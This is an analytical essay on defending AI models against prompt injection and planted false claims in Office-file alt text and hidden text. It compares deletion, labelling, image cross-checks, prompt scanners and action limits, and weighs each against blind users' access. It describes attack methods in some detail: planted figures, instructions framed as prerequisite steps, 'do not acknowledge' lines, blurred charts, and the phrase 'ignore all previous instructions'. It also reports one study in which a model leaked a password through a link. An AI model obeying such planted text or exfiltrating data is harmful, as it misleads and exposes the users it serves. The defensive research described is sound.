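Prism relies on the fact that the OOXML standard fixes most of what Office displays. One tag marks hidden text, for example, and a number format determines how Excel shows a stored value. A program can therefore work out much of what a reader sees without drawing the page. The part of Prism that does this is called the static interpreter. Li writes its five steps as nested functions, with the innermost running first:

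```
C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))
```

Here f is the Office file and C(f) is the text that the model receives.

1. `atoms` collects the pieces of content, such as runs of text and spreadsheet cells.
2. `visible` removes the pieces that the default view hides.
3. `display` applies formatting. If a cell stores 1,000,000 and Excel shows it in thousands, the model receives 1,000.
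4. `order` arranges the pieces in the order that the standard defines.
5. `serialize` joins them into text.

Some rules depend on context. White text disappears only if the page is also white, and a footer stays only if the document's body refers to it. In Li's compliance report, `visible` removes the hidden claim about a security certification. It presumably also removes the claim in the picture's alt text, since Li classes alt text as invisible.

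Even under the standard, different programs can place a floating text box differently. In Li's example, a paragraph reads "the contract is valid", and a floating box containing "not" may land before "valid". For such cases Prism has a slower component, the render oracle. It draws the document with both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, has a vision-language model transcribe the text in each image, and compares the results. If the transcriptions differ, it flags the passage as ambiguous.

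A developer can replace the usual extractor with Prism or run Prism alongside it as a check. In checking mode, Prism compares the extractor's output with its own reconstruction and reports the differences. Li recommends this mode for coding agents because they choose their own tools for reading files.

### Test results

Prism corrected all of Li's original attacks. Li then made 28 more documents, seven for each of four tricks: hiding text, putting important text where extractors miss it, using misleading number formats, and hiding a prefix such as "un" before a visible word.

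| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 28 added documents | Prism recovered the sighted reader's text in all 28 |
| Three models' answers about those documents | 84 of 84 misled by ordinary extraction, 0 of 84 with Prism |
| 17 invisible places for text in Word and Excel files | Prism output text from none |
| 10 visible places for text in Word files | Prism recovered all 10 |
| 26 PowerPoint layouts | Render oracle found the right order in all 14 that had one |
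| 193 harmless files | Checking mode flagged 5 (2.6%) |
| Average time per document | 0.5 ms for the static interpreter, 12 s for the render oracle |

These are strong results for Word and Excel, but the static interpreter doesn't yet cover the content of PowerPoint files, the format for which Li lists alt text as part of markitdown's output. Slide decks therefore depend on the render oracle, and 99% of the presentations in Li's sample had several positioned text shapes that would need it. The oracle reads images of the slides, so it wouldn't pick up alt text, but it takes about 24,000 times as long as the static interpreter.

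Prism can also miss hidden text. In a separate test, text half a point high got past both the static interpreter and a version of the oracle that read a PDF's text layer instead of the image. Li hasn't tested the image-reading oracle on text that small. Visible text might also steer the transcribing model, a risk he leaves to future work.

The 193 harmless files came from the test collection of Apache POI, a programming library for Office formats, and may not resemble the reports and slides that people usually upload. The low rate of false alarms is also hard to interpret for alt text, because Li doesn't say how checking mode treats it or how many of the 193 files had any. If checking mode reports alt text as hidden content, it should raise a false alarm for any properly described picture whose description the extractor passes on. If it ignores alt text, it would miss a claim planted there.

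### Whose view counts as the human view?

The text that Prism rebuilds, which Li calls the "human view", is what a sighted person sees. A blind colleague can hear the alt text on the same slide in the same default view. Li acknowledges that his labels depend on the default view. Sighted people sometimes see alt text too, outside Office. According to Microsoft, most browsers show it when the pointer moves over a picture in a document saved as a web page.

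Prism follows the standard's rules for display, but the standard also provides alt text for programs that don't display the picture. A model that reads only text is one of those programs. It can't see the bars, so removing the description leaves it with less information than either the sighted manager or the blind colleague gets.

Other accessibility content can also sit outside the default view. Microsoft's *Make your PowerPoint presentations accessible to people with disabilities* tells authors they can place a slide's title off the slide, where a screen reader can still find it. Li counts off-slide text as invisible and found it in 5% of real presentations, but he doesn't report how much of that text was slide titles. If the title "First-quarter sales" was off the slide, a defence based on the default view would remove both the title and the description of the chart.

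Li's tests don't measure this kind of loss. He didn't count how many real files contain alt text, and none of his questions to the models was about a picture. He asked about a certification, a pressure limit, an invoice total and whether a transfer was authorised, all of which a model could answer correctly without any image descriptions. The score of 0 out of 84 shows that Prism stopped the models from being misled, but not that their answers were as complete as before.

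### The sales chart with and without its description

Suppose the sales chart is a picture in a Word file. A colleague asks a text-only assistant for the March figure, which appears nowhere else in the document. If the assistant uses pandoc, its model receives roughly this line:

```markdown
![Bar chart. Sales rise from 40 units in January to 65 in March.](media/image1.png "First-quarter sales")
```

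The assistant can answer 65. If a program deletes only the description, this remains:

```markdown
![](media/image1.png "First-quarter sales")
```

The assistant can now report that the document has a picture about first-quarter sales, but can't give the figures. Prism's static interpreter would probably omit the picture entirely, because it outputs text and the picture contains no text it can read. The assistant might then wrongly reply that the document doesn't mention March sales.

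On a slide, Prism's render oracle might recover a little more. Its vision-language model transcribes visible text, so it could capture the names of the months or a "65" printed above a bar. But it only transcribes text, so the height of a bar without a printed number would be lost.

The likely answers depend on what was in the description field:

| Description in the file | Likely answer with alt text | Likely answer without it |
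|---|---|---|
| 65 for March, matching the bars | 65 | No figure |
| A planted 95 for March | 95 | No figure |
| 65, plus an order to leave refunds out of summaries | 65, but a later summary may omit refunds | No figure, and refunds stay in the summary |
| Nothing | No figure | No figure |

Deletion turns right and wrong answers alike into missing ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often descriptions are false and how much harm a wrong answer does. Let p be the share of such questions for which the description is false, W the cost of a wrong answer and M the cost of a missing one. Deleting the description is better on average when:

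```
p × W > M
```

If a wrong figure does 50 times as much harm as a missing one, deleting alt text reduces overall harm when more than one description in 50 is false. Nobody seems to have measured how often descriptions in Office files are false. The rate is probably very low for a company's own reports, where most errors would be accidental, and higher for contract bids from strangers.

The cost of a missing answer, M, also differs between readers. The sighted manager can look at the chart, so M is small. M is much larger for the blind colleague if they usually read the document through the assistant. They could open the original and listen to the description, but they would first have to know that the chart exists.

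A program that deletes descriptions could reduce this loss by leaving a note in their place, such as "[picture: description removed]". The assistant could then tell the colleague that there is a picture to check in the original file. Without the note, nobody could tell whether a program deleted the description or the author never wrote one, because the file format doesn't record deletions.

### Removing only the fields that nobody hears

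A more selective program could remove only text that screen readers don't speak, which would keep ordinary descriptions available to blind readers. But it's hard to determine which text screen readers skip.

| Field | What the documentation supports | Likely loss if the model doesn't get it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of an ordinary picture | Screen readers speak it | The content of the picture |
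| Title | Microsoft intended it for listeners | A short summary |
| Object name | Unclear | Usually little |
| Description of an object marked as decorative | PowerPoint's PDF export leaves the object out of the accessibility tags | Usually nothing |

Object names look like the safest text to remove, because most are labels such as "Picture 3". WebAIM's tests cover alt text and don't show whether JAWS or NVDA reads names aloud in Office files. A design specification from Apache OpenOffice, another free office suite, describes three text elements of a drawing object, apparently including the name, and notes that document readers may use them to give disabled people a better overview of the document. OpenOffice is a different program with a different file format, but developers still shouldn't assume that screen readers always skip names.

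Since the standard requires every object to have a name, a program that edits the file would have to replace names with neutral ones, such as "Picture 1" for "sales-q1.png". This would block planted text that reaches a model through object names, as it can with markitdown or pandoc's PowerPoint reader. The loss would be small unless the description field was empty and the file name was the only clue to what the picture showed.

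The title should usually stay, since Microsoft meant it for people who use screen readers.

Objects marked as decorative are better documented. In an exported PDF they become artifacts, which screen readers ignore, so a listener shouldn't hear any description on them. There appears to be no documentation of what a listener hears in the original file when someone has edited the XML to give an object both the decorative mark and a description.

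A program should remove only the description of a decorative object and keep the object's visible text. WebAIM notes that authors can mark text boxes and WordArt in PowerPoint as decorative, and a text box may contain words that sighted readers can see. Deleting everything that becomes an artifact in a PDF is also unsafe, because Microsoft's list of artifacts includes headers, footers and the text inside SmartArt.

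According to WebAIM, Microsoft's PDF export includes a group's description as well as the descriptions or text of the objects inside it. A program that keeps only the group's description would remove text that screen reader users can hear in the PDF.

Selective removal loses little, but it doesn't stop the simplest attack. A sender can put a false figure, such as 95, in the description of an ordinary picture, and the model will still receive it. Selective removal can force an attacker to use fields that a blind reader might hear, but this helps only if someone listens and recognises the text as false.

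### Why file-cleaning tools are a poor substitute

Office already has a tool for removing hidden data, Document Inspector, which authors can run in Word and PowerPoint from File > Info before they share a document. Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks* lists what it finds. The Word list includes comments, document properties, headers, footers, text formatted as hidden and objects formatted as invisible. The PowerPoint list includes speaker notes and off-slide content, but neither list includes alt text.

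Document Inspector should therefore remove the hidden certification from Li's compliance report but leave the vendor's false approval in the alt text. It also can't detect white text on a white background, one of the most common ways of hiding text. Microsoft lets organisations add their own inspection modules, one of which could presumably look for alt text.

The tool can also remove useful content. Its off-slide inspector finds text boxes outside the slide, which could include a title that an author put there for screen reader users. Its header and footer inspector removes text that everyone can see. In one of Li's test documents, a pump manual, the maximum safe pressure is in the footer. Users can choose which inspections to run, but clicking Remove All next to the wrong result could delete important information. Microsoft recommends working on a copy, because Office can't always restore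 what the tool removes.

Charts can also lose their alt text indirectly. Document Inspector can find an embedded Excel chart but not remove it. Microsoft's *Embedded files or objects found* suggests converting the chart to a picture to keep it without the data behind it. WebAIM found that pasting an object as a picture erases its alt text. An author who followed this advice with the sales chart would delete both the spreadsheet data and the alt text, and might not notice either loss on the slide.

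Duke University's *Scrub documents of hidden sensitive data* recommends using Document Inspector on a copy and saving Word and PowerPoint files in a "flat" format such as PDF, RTF or plain text. A PDF made with Microsoft's export keeps nearly all the alt text, while a plain-text file has no pictures to attach it to. Digital Confidence's *Document Inspector*, a page promoting the company's own product BatchPurifier, says that this commercial cleaner can also clean many files at once and remove data from inside embedded images, such as a photo's coordinates. Anyone who uses such a tool should first test what it does to alt text.

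Some organisations also use content disarm and reconstruction, which takes an incoming file apart and rebuilds it from the parts that conform to the format. This helps against malware, but Li argues that his files would pass because they are valid and contain no malicious code. The same applies to a file whose alt text is an ordinary description with a false number in it.

All these tools were designed to protect authors' secrets or recipients' computers, and they change the file itself. Deleting alt text from the file takes it away from blind readers and can cause the legal problems described earlier. Prism changes only the text sent to the model and leaves the original slide unchanged. An organisation that decides to delete alt text should delete it only from the text sent to the model.

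### The security case for removal

The best argument for deletion is that it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, which is hard when the attack is only an incorrect number. An attacker who fails once can reword an instruction and try again, as Chen and colleagues' automated attacker did, but rewording doesn't help if the program deletes the field whatever it contains.

Deletion is also fast and predictable. It needs no second model, which might make mistakes or follow the planted text. A developer can check that it works with the nonsense-word test described earlier.

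How much this protection matters depends on what the assistant can do. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, warns that if an agent has access to private data and reads untrusted content, an attacker may be able to use it to get the data out. He adds that success depends on the agent's authority and on how it handles the content. A chatbot that can only answer questions might give a wrong sales figure, while an agent that can read a mailbox and send messages might forward confidential email. The case for removing alt text from strangers' files is therefore much stronger for the agent.

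Deleting alt text closes only one route for prompt injection. An attacker could put the same sentence in tiny print, or in visible text on page 40 where nobody will look. Removing alt text but leaving speaker notes and hidden text would achieve very little, because white or hidden text is easier to add. The benefit comes mainly from removing every hidden channel together, as Prism tries to do, but then the model also loses more legitimate content.

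### The accessibility reply

Le Hegaret's paper covers how the web should adapt to AI agents. He wrote it to start a discussion at W3C's annual meeting in October 2026, and Cornelißen (2026) stresses in *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* that it is neither a standard nor an official recommendation. The paper's accessibility proposals are still relevant to alt text in Office files.

The paper contains a draft declaration of nine principles. Accessibility.build's *W3C’s Plan for the Agentic Web Puts Accessibility First on Paper* (2026) quotes the seventh, "Accessibility for people comes first", and explains that it opposes repurposing alt text for machines at the expense of humans. The paper also includes a request that the W3C group responsible for ARIA, the accessibility markup used on web pages, draft guidance against misuse such as placing prompts for AI agents in ARIA labels. If an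 agent's needs conflict with a person's, the person's needs should take priority.

These principles clearly count against deleting alt text from the file that people receive, but they don't settle whether a model should get it. A model can read an honest description without affecting a blind colleague's ability to hear it.

Keeping alt text away from models could also help screen reader users. Accessibility.build points out that once website owners learn that agents read accessibility markup, they may be tempted to fill it with keywords and hints for the agents, which screen reader users then have to listen to. People writing Word files might do the same, such as by adding sales language to a picture's description in the hope that an assistant will repeat it. If assistants never received alt text, they would have less reason to do this.

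The incentive can also help blind readers. Accessibility.build has argued that businesses that ignored screen reader users for years are now fixing their accessibility markup because agents read it. Zong and Elavsky (2026) object to these priorities in *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People*. Still, an author who describes a chart so that Copilot can summarise it has also described it for a blind colleague. If assistants discard the description, that author has one less reason to write it.

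The most direct objection to deletion is that a blind person who uses the assistant to read a report loses the descriptions written for them. Cloud Four's *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* quotes the team behind Apple's Safari browser, which argues that an agent acting for a user "is, in effect, assistive technology" and should operate a website as the user would. The team was criticising a plan to give agents richer information than screen readers get. Deleting alt text does the opposite, giving the assistant less information than a screen reader gets.

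Machine descriptions could fill part of the gap if the assistant can also process the picture, within the limits described earlier. According to Accessibility.build, the W3C paper makes the same point and warns that machine descriptions shouldn't entirely replace what authors write.

Deleting all alt text is therefore easiest to justify for an agent that automatically processes strangers' files and can take actions with serious consequences. It is much harder to justify for an assistant that people use to read documents, especially if the assistant can't see the pictures. A company could apply different rules to the two, but it shouldn't make blind employees identify themselves to get the descriptions. It would be simpler to let any user ask the assistant to include them.

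## Can an assistant use alt text without obeying it?

An assistant can usually use alt text without obeying it, but no single defence is enough. A developer who keeps alt text can label it as untrusted, compare it with the picture, scan it for prompts, show it to the user, or restrict what the assistant does after reading it. Labels make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but persistent attackers get past them, and a label doesn't correct a false number in the alt text. Nobody seems to have tested any of these defences on alt text in Office files, so the evidence comes from emails, PDFs, photographs and simulated tools.

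### Labelling alt text as untrusted

Pandoc's Markdown puts alt text in square brackets, but it doesn't record who wrote the text or whether it appears on the page. A developer could give the model that information by putting each description in a field of its own:

```json
{
  "type": "alt_text",
  "object": "picture on slide 4",
  "source": "outside sender",
  "visible_on_slide": false,
  "text": "Bar chart. Sales rise from 40 units in January to 65 in March."
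}
```

The developer's standing instructions to the model would explain that the text field describes a picture and that the model should never follow instructions in it. The program also has to escape any quotation marks in the description. Otherwise a sender could close the field early and add text that seems to come from the developer.

Researchers have tried several versions of this idea:

- Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted and untrusted text apart, and the prompt explains how to treat them.
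- Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model doesn't lose track of it.
- Structured queries, or StruQ, keep instructions and data in separate parts of the input and train the model on sample attacks. Meta SecAlign uses similar training for agents.
- An instruction hierarchy is an order of priority that developers train into a model, in which the developer and the user outrank any text in a file.

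These methods work quite well against attacks that don't change. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that 73.2% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 41.0% with a content filter. Adding boundary markers and separate levels of privilege lowered the success rate to 23.4%, and the full set of defences lowered it to 8.7%. Most of the attacks that still worked were sophisticated.

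### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can study a defence and rewrite the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this to 12 published defences, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants. These are the success rates for the defences that separate instructions from data:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
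|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ | – | Every case tested |

The human participants also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

Many of the successful attacks didn't tell the model to ignore the user. One presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to finish before doing what the user wanted. Attacks on StruQ imitated the developer's instructions. In the alt text of the sales chart, a sender might write that the March figure is locked and that the assistant must open a certain link to unlock it. Opening the link would then seem necessary to answer the user's question, so the model may comply even if the label marks the text as untrusted.

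Models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) describes a newer test, which gave models 100 simulated tasks, such as booking a tutoring session, and hid the attack in the last result that a tool returned. The attacker's goal was always an unrelated but harmless action, such as logging someone's blood pressure, so the researchers could measure whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions separately from whether it recognises something dangerous.

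The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent could try 20 versions of the attack, read the score, consult a list of the best attempts and leave notes for its teammates. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the defending models resisted in this share of the tasks:

| Defending model | First 150 attempts | All 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
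| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Resistance also depends heavily on the attacker. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in all 100 tasks. The researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside its models, so the finished products may resist more attacks.

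Someone who emails a single Word file can test the attack on their own account first, even though they don't get 320 attempts at the recipient's assistant. A developer who uses one of the weaker models in the table should assume that a determined sender will succeed, however the alt text is labeled. Kurakin and colleagues advise against relying on the model's training alone, even for the strongest models.

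### Why a label doesn't stop a planted claim

Labels are meant to stop a model from following instructions from the wrong person. They don't show whether a description is accurate, such as whether March sales were 65 or 95. A developer could tell the model to treat all alt text as unreliable, but then it couldn't use the accurate descriptions either, which is much the same as deleting them.

A small experiment shows how a model can reject instructions and still let hidden content change its work. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. Invisible text added a sixth question, a demand that the solver identify itself, and a request for a cryptographic signature.

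Both assistants ignored the odd requests and solved the sixth question. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions. These answers show that "treat this as data" doesn't specify what the model should do with the data. Howard ran each version of the quiz only once per assistant, so the result doesn't show how often assistants behave this way.

Labels can still help with false claims by letting the model name its source. "March sales were 95, according to the chart's alt text" is a better answer than "March sales were 95" because the user knows where to look. In Howard's test, Claude's answer sheet similarly mentioned that the sixth question wasn't on the printed page.

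### Checking the description against the picture

A vision-language model can compare the chart image with its alt text. If the bars show 65 and the alt text gives 95, the assistant can warn the user or withhold the number.

The obvious way to do this is to give the model both and ask whether they agree, but the text can change what the model reports seeing. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this with 499 pictures of unusual scenes. They paired each picture with a false sentence describing what people would normally expect and asked a question about the picture. In one condition, the model received everything at once. In another, it first described the picture without seeing the sentence, and a second call then weighed that description against the sentence. These are the accuracy figures:

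| Model | Picture and text together | Picture first, then text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 68.0% |

Some of GPT-5.1's gain came from splitting the work into two calls. When the first call also included the false sentence, accuracy was 63.7%. The wording of the false text also mattered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false sentences for the main test. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with everything together and 85.0% with the picture first.

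For the sales chart, the first call would receive only the picture and the question "What were sales in March?" A simple program could then compare the answer with the number in the alt text. An instruction in the alt text also can't influence how the model reads the chart, because that model never receives the alt text. If a second model makes the comparison instead, an attacker could still try to persuade it that the description is correct.

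If a developer uses a single call, the image should probably come before the alt text. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that models relied on false text even more when it came before the image.

### Blurry pictures

Whether a model believes the picture or the text also depends on how clear each one is. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small models questions for which a picture and a passage supported different answers. They blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages by varying amounts. A simple formula predicted the models' preferences well:

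```
preference = (w_text × e_text) + (w_picture × e_picture) + prior
```

The preference is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses the text's answer over the picture's. A positive value means the text's answer is more likely. Each `e` measures how strongly one source alone would move the model towards the text's answer, so `e_picture` is normally negative. Each `w` is the weight a particular model gives to that kind of source. The prior is the model's preference before it receives either source.

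Suppose the alt text gives a value of 95 and the bars show 65. A sharp chart makes `e_picture` strongly negative, so the model answers 65. Blurring the chart moves `e_picture` towards zero while `e_text` stays the same, so with enough blur the answer changes to 95. On document images, mild blur was enough to switch one model, Qwen3.5-4B, from the picture's answer to the text's.

This is a problem for a checker because the sender supplies both the alt text and the picture. A sender who wants the model to believe a false description can insert a small, blurry chart, which wouldn't look suspicious in an ordinary slide deck. A checker should therefore be able to report that it can't read the picture, instead of relying on the description.

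### How well do models spot mismatches?

The closest test to a slide with a false description is *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, in which Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025) planted 534 errors in web pages, slides, charts and posters and asked models to find them. OpenAI's o1 did best, finding 51% overall and 59% in the office files. Conflicting numbers were hard for every model. In *THEMIS* (2026), which tests models on signs of fraud in scientific papers, o4-mini-high had the best accuracy on conflicts between text and images, at 66.33%.

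Both tests used models that are now old. MMIR's task was also harder than checking alt text because the models had to find an error somewhere on a crowded page, while an alt text checker knows which picture and description to compare. Current models would probably do considerably better, at least on clear charts with printed numbers.

A checker can also fail when its input is incomplete. *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation* (2025) tested how well five models from early 2025 could judge the quality of alt text in academic papers. Their accuracy ranged from 40% to 70%. When the researchers withheld the alt text, Claude 3.5 often wrote its own description and then graded that. A program should check that a description exists before asking a model whether it is accurate.

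Newer models still report things that aren't in a picture. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) asked three recent models to describe clinical photographs. On 40 photographs that mostly showed normal or harmless findings, GPT-6 Astra reported something that wasn't there in 37.5% of cases, Gemini 4 Argon in 35% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 25%. Medical photographs are much harder to interpret than bar charts, so these rates don't carry over directly. But they suggest that a checker would sometimes wrongly flag an honest author's description, especially a detailed description of a photo.

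### False alarms and misses

A checker that flags any alt text it can't confirm from the image would also flag facts that only the author knows, such as a note that the March figure is provisional. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) used a similar rule to grade machine descriptions, counting any text without matching visual evidence as an error. That makes sense for catching details a model made up, but it would be too strict for alt text written by people.

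A better checker would determine whether the picture supports the description, contradicts it, or does neither, and would warn only about contradictions. It would then accept the author's note that the figure is provisional, but also any false claim that the picture doesn't contradict, such as the vendor's approval in Li's compliance report.

Researchers who study misinformation have the same difficulty with news photos. *MiD-VLM* (2026) describes genuine photos paired with captions about a different event, where the photo and the caption each look plausible on their own. *NepOOC-M* (2026) notes that some detection methods search the web for evidence of a photo's origin. This may work for a news photo, but the web is unlikely to have a private company's sales figures for last quarter.

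An attacker who knows about the checker can therefore avoid claims that the picture contradicts. They could describe the bars correctly, with March at 65, and add that the company later revised that figure to 95. The picture doesn't contradict this, and an assistant might reasonably report the revised number.

False alarms matter more when false descriptions are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 descriptions, suppose that 10 are false, and that a checker catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It would raise 107 alarms, of which 99 would be mistakes. Users who see that many mistaken warnings will probably stop reading them. It would therefore make sense to check only the descriptions that the assistant uses in an answer, or those with numbers in them.

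Checking also takes more computation than the other software defences, because a model has to process each picture. An assistant that already renders every page as an image would need less extra computation.

### Scanning for hidden prompts

Several tools look for text in a document that a person can't see but a model might obey. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, presents one that combines two tests. It looks for suspicious phrases and then checks whether those phrases are visible on the page:

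```
for each block of text in the document:
    suspicious = phrases that resemble known prompts
    if there are any:
        make an image of that part of the page
        seen = the words that OCR finds in the image
        hidden = words in the block that are not in seen
        report phrases that are both suspicious and hidden
```

Optical character recognition (OCR) software reads text from images. By default, PhantomLint compares the document with ten sample phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "give a positive review". It measures similarity with a language model, so the wording doesn't have to be identical.

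Murray ran PhantomLint on all 3,257 available papers accepted by a large machine learning conference in 2025, and it raised only three alarms, all false. It found the hidden prompt in each of 113 real documents that contained one, mostly résumés and academic papers, and raised no alarm on six documents in which the prompt was visible. It took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop.

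PhantomLint doesn't read alt text, so it wouldn't flag ordinary alt text or most malicious alt text. On web pages it reads the text between tags, and in PDFs it reads blocks of text on the page. Word files have to be converted to PDFs before PhantomLint can check them.

A developer could extend the tool to read alt text, but the visibility test would then be almost useless. Alt text never appears on the page, so nearly every description would count as hidden, including the honest ones. The result would depend entirely on the check for suspicious phrases. "Sales rise from 40 units in January to 65 in March" resembles none of those phrases, so it would pass, and so would the same sentence with 65 changed to 95. A slide about prompt injection could trigger a false alarm if its alt text accurately described a screenshot containing "ignore all previous instructions".

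Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, built a much larger test with 29,322 generated PDFs, of which 9,774 had hidden instructions. Their best detector uses both the wording of the text and signs of how someone hid it, such as tiny fonts, white text and positions off the page. On 2,919 PDFs that they had kept out of its training, the results were:

| | Detector raised an alarm | Detector raised no alarm |
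|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 971 | 2 |
| No hidden instructions | 78 | 1,868 |

The detector missed almost nothing, but it wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta that received only the extracted text, found just 25% of the hidden instructions. The way text is hidden can therefore be a useful clue.

Alt text doesn't offer the same clues, because a description has no font size, colour or position. Thienpreecha and Subramanian put their hidden instructions among the PDF's drawing commands, not in the tags that hold alt text, so their results don't show whether the detector would find an instruction in alt text or how often it would flag an ordinary description. They used artificial one-page PDFs and didn't adapt the attacks to the detector. On one unfamiliar type of attack, in which the first letters of words or lines spell out a message, the detector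 did worse than chance at telling the malicious file from its harmless twin.

Attackers who adapt to a detector can usually get past it. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors they tested, including PromptGuard, and 71% of the time against the fourth. One successful attack looked like a routine note about company policy. A detector strict enough to catch such notes would also flag a lot of ordinary business writing.

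Scanning can still stop careless attackers. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest to attack an email assistant, many attempts got the assistant to send the email the attacker wanted but failed because a detector caught them. A scanner for Office files could also look for simple signs specific to alt text, such as a description on an object marked as decorative, which Word and PowerPoint don't normally allow. Length is a weaker sign, because some honest authors write far too much.

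### Showing the alt text beside the answer

An assistant could show the sighted manager the alt text it used. After "March sales were 95 units", it might display the chart with the description underneath, labeled "From the alt text of the picture on slide 4". The manager would see that the last bar stops at 65.

This gives people information that Office hides by default, when they need it. It also works against planted claims that no filter could recognise. For example, a manager may know that a vendor's approval is still pending, even if nothing in the document contradicts a planted claim that the vendor was approved.

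No study seems to have tested whether users notice false alt text in such a display. Li's trials provide indirect support, because coding agents that looked inside the file often reported the discrepancy in their answers. Antigravity, for example, reported that a spreadsheet cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000, which lets a user who reads the answer decide which number is right.

The program should produce the display directly from the file. If the model produces it instead, an instruction in the alt text could tell the model not to mention that instruction. Murray found an example in an academic paper, where a hidden prompt told AI reviewers to insert a certain phrase and added "Do not acknowledge this instruction".

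The display should also be selective, since few people will read every description on a busy slide after every question. It isn't always possible to tell which descriptions influenced a summary, so a reasonable approach is to show any description that shares a number or name with the answer.

This defence fails when nobody looks at the box. An agent that processes invoices overnight has no user to show it to, and a busy manager may learn to ignore it. The defence also protects only people who can see the picture, although it tells a blind colleague that the answer came from alt text and needs checking elsewhere. The box must work with a screen reader, or the assistant would be hiding alt text from the people it was written for.

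### Limiting what the assistant can do

The last option is to assume that some planted instructions will get through and to limit the harm they can do. After the assistant reads a file from outside the organisation, the program around the model could block the assistant from sending messages, opening web links, changing files or reading other private data. Or it could require the user's approval for each action.

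Ordinary software enforces the limit. An instruction may cause the model to try to send an email, but it can't make the software allow it, because the software has no rule for making exceptions. Kurakin and colleagues name two designs of this general kind, CaMeL and FIDES. FIDES uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares defences inside and outside the model. Its setting was different: automated attackers typed directly to a chatbot and tried to make it reveal secret information. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, and the strongest lasted between 247 and 277 rounds. A filter that checked the model's output before anyone received it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A limit on an office assistant's actions may not work as well, because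 harmful actions are harder to recognise than secrets, but the result supports putting the limit outside the model.

Deciding which actions to limit is harder. Kurakin and colleagues point out that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are routine jobs, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. Even a chatbot without an email tool may be able to send data out by putting it in a web link, as Grok 3 did with a password in the test by Lian and colleagues.

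A practical set of rules for the sales presentation might be:

1. The assistant may summarise the file and answer questions about it without approval.
2. It needs approval to send anything to an address that the user didn't supply.
3. It may not open or display links that it built from private data.
4. These limits last as long as text from the file remains in the conversation or in the assistant's memory.

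The fourth rule matters because an instruction in alt text can take effect later. If the manager uploads the slides on Monday and asks the same assistant to answer email on Tuesday, the alt text may still be in the text the model reads. The program also has to identify which files come from outsiders. A colleague may forward a supplier's presentation, so the sender's address doesn't prove who wrote the alt text.

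Limits on an assistant's actions don't prevent a false figure from appearing in its answer. They may not even stop the figure from spreading, since an assistant with permission to fill in a budget can enter it there. Limits also make the assistant less useful to the many people who want it to read an attachment and then act on it. Requiring approval for each action has a further problem, because someone who has to approve twenty a day may start doing so without reading them. Limits do have one clear advantage for blind users, which is that the assistant can still use every description.

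### The options compared

The table includes the two simplest options, passing alt text to the model unchanged and deleting it from the model's copy. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence in this and earlier sections, since no study compares all seven options on Office files.

| Option | Stops instructions in alt text? | Stops planted claims in alt text? | Keeps access for blind users? | Cost |
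|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass it unchanged | Only if the model resists them itself | No | Yes | None |
| Label it as untrusted | Often, but not against persistent attackers | No, though the answer can name its source | Yes | Very low |
| Check it against the picture | Sometimes, if the text doesn't fit the picture | Only claims that the picture contradicts | Yes, if users can still get flagged descriptions | At least one image reading per picture, plus false alarms |
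| Scan it for prompts | Familiar wording only | No | Yes, if users can still get flagged descriptions | Low for text alone; about a minute per paper for PhantomLint |
| Show it to the sighted user | No, but the user may notice them | Only claims that the user recognises as false | Yes, if the display works with a screen reader | The user's time and attention |
| Limit the assistant's actions | No, but it prevents many of the worst results | No | Yes | Less automation and more requests for approval |
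| Delete it from the model's copy | Yes | Yes | No, unless the user opens the original file | Very low to run, but the assistant loses accurate descriptions |
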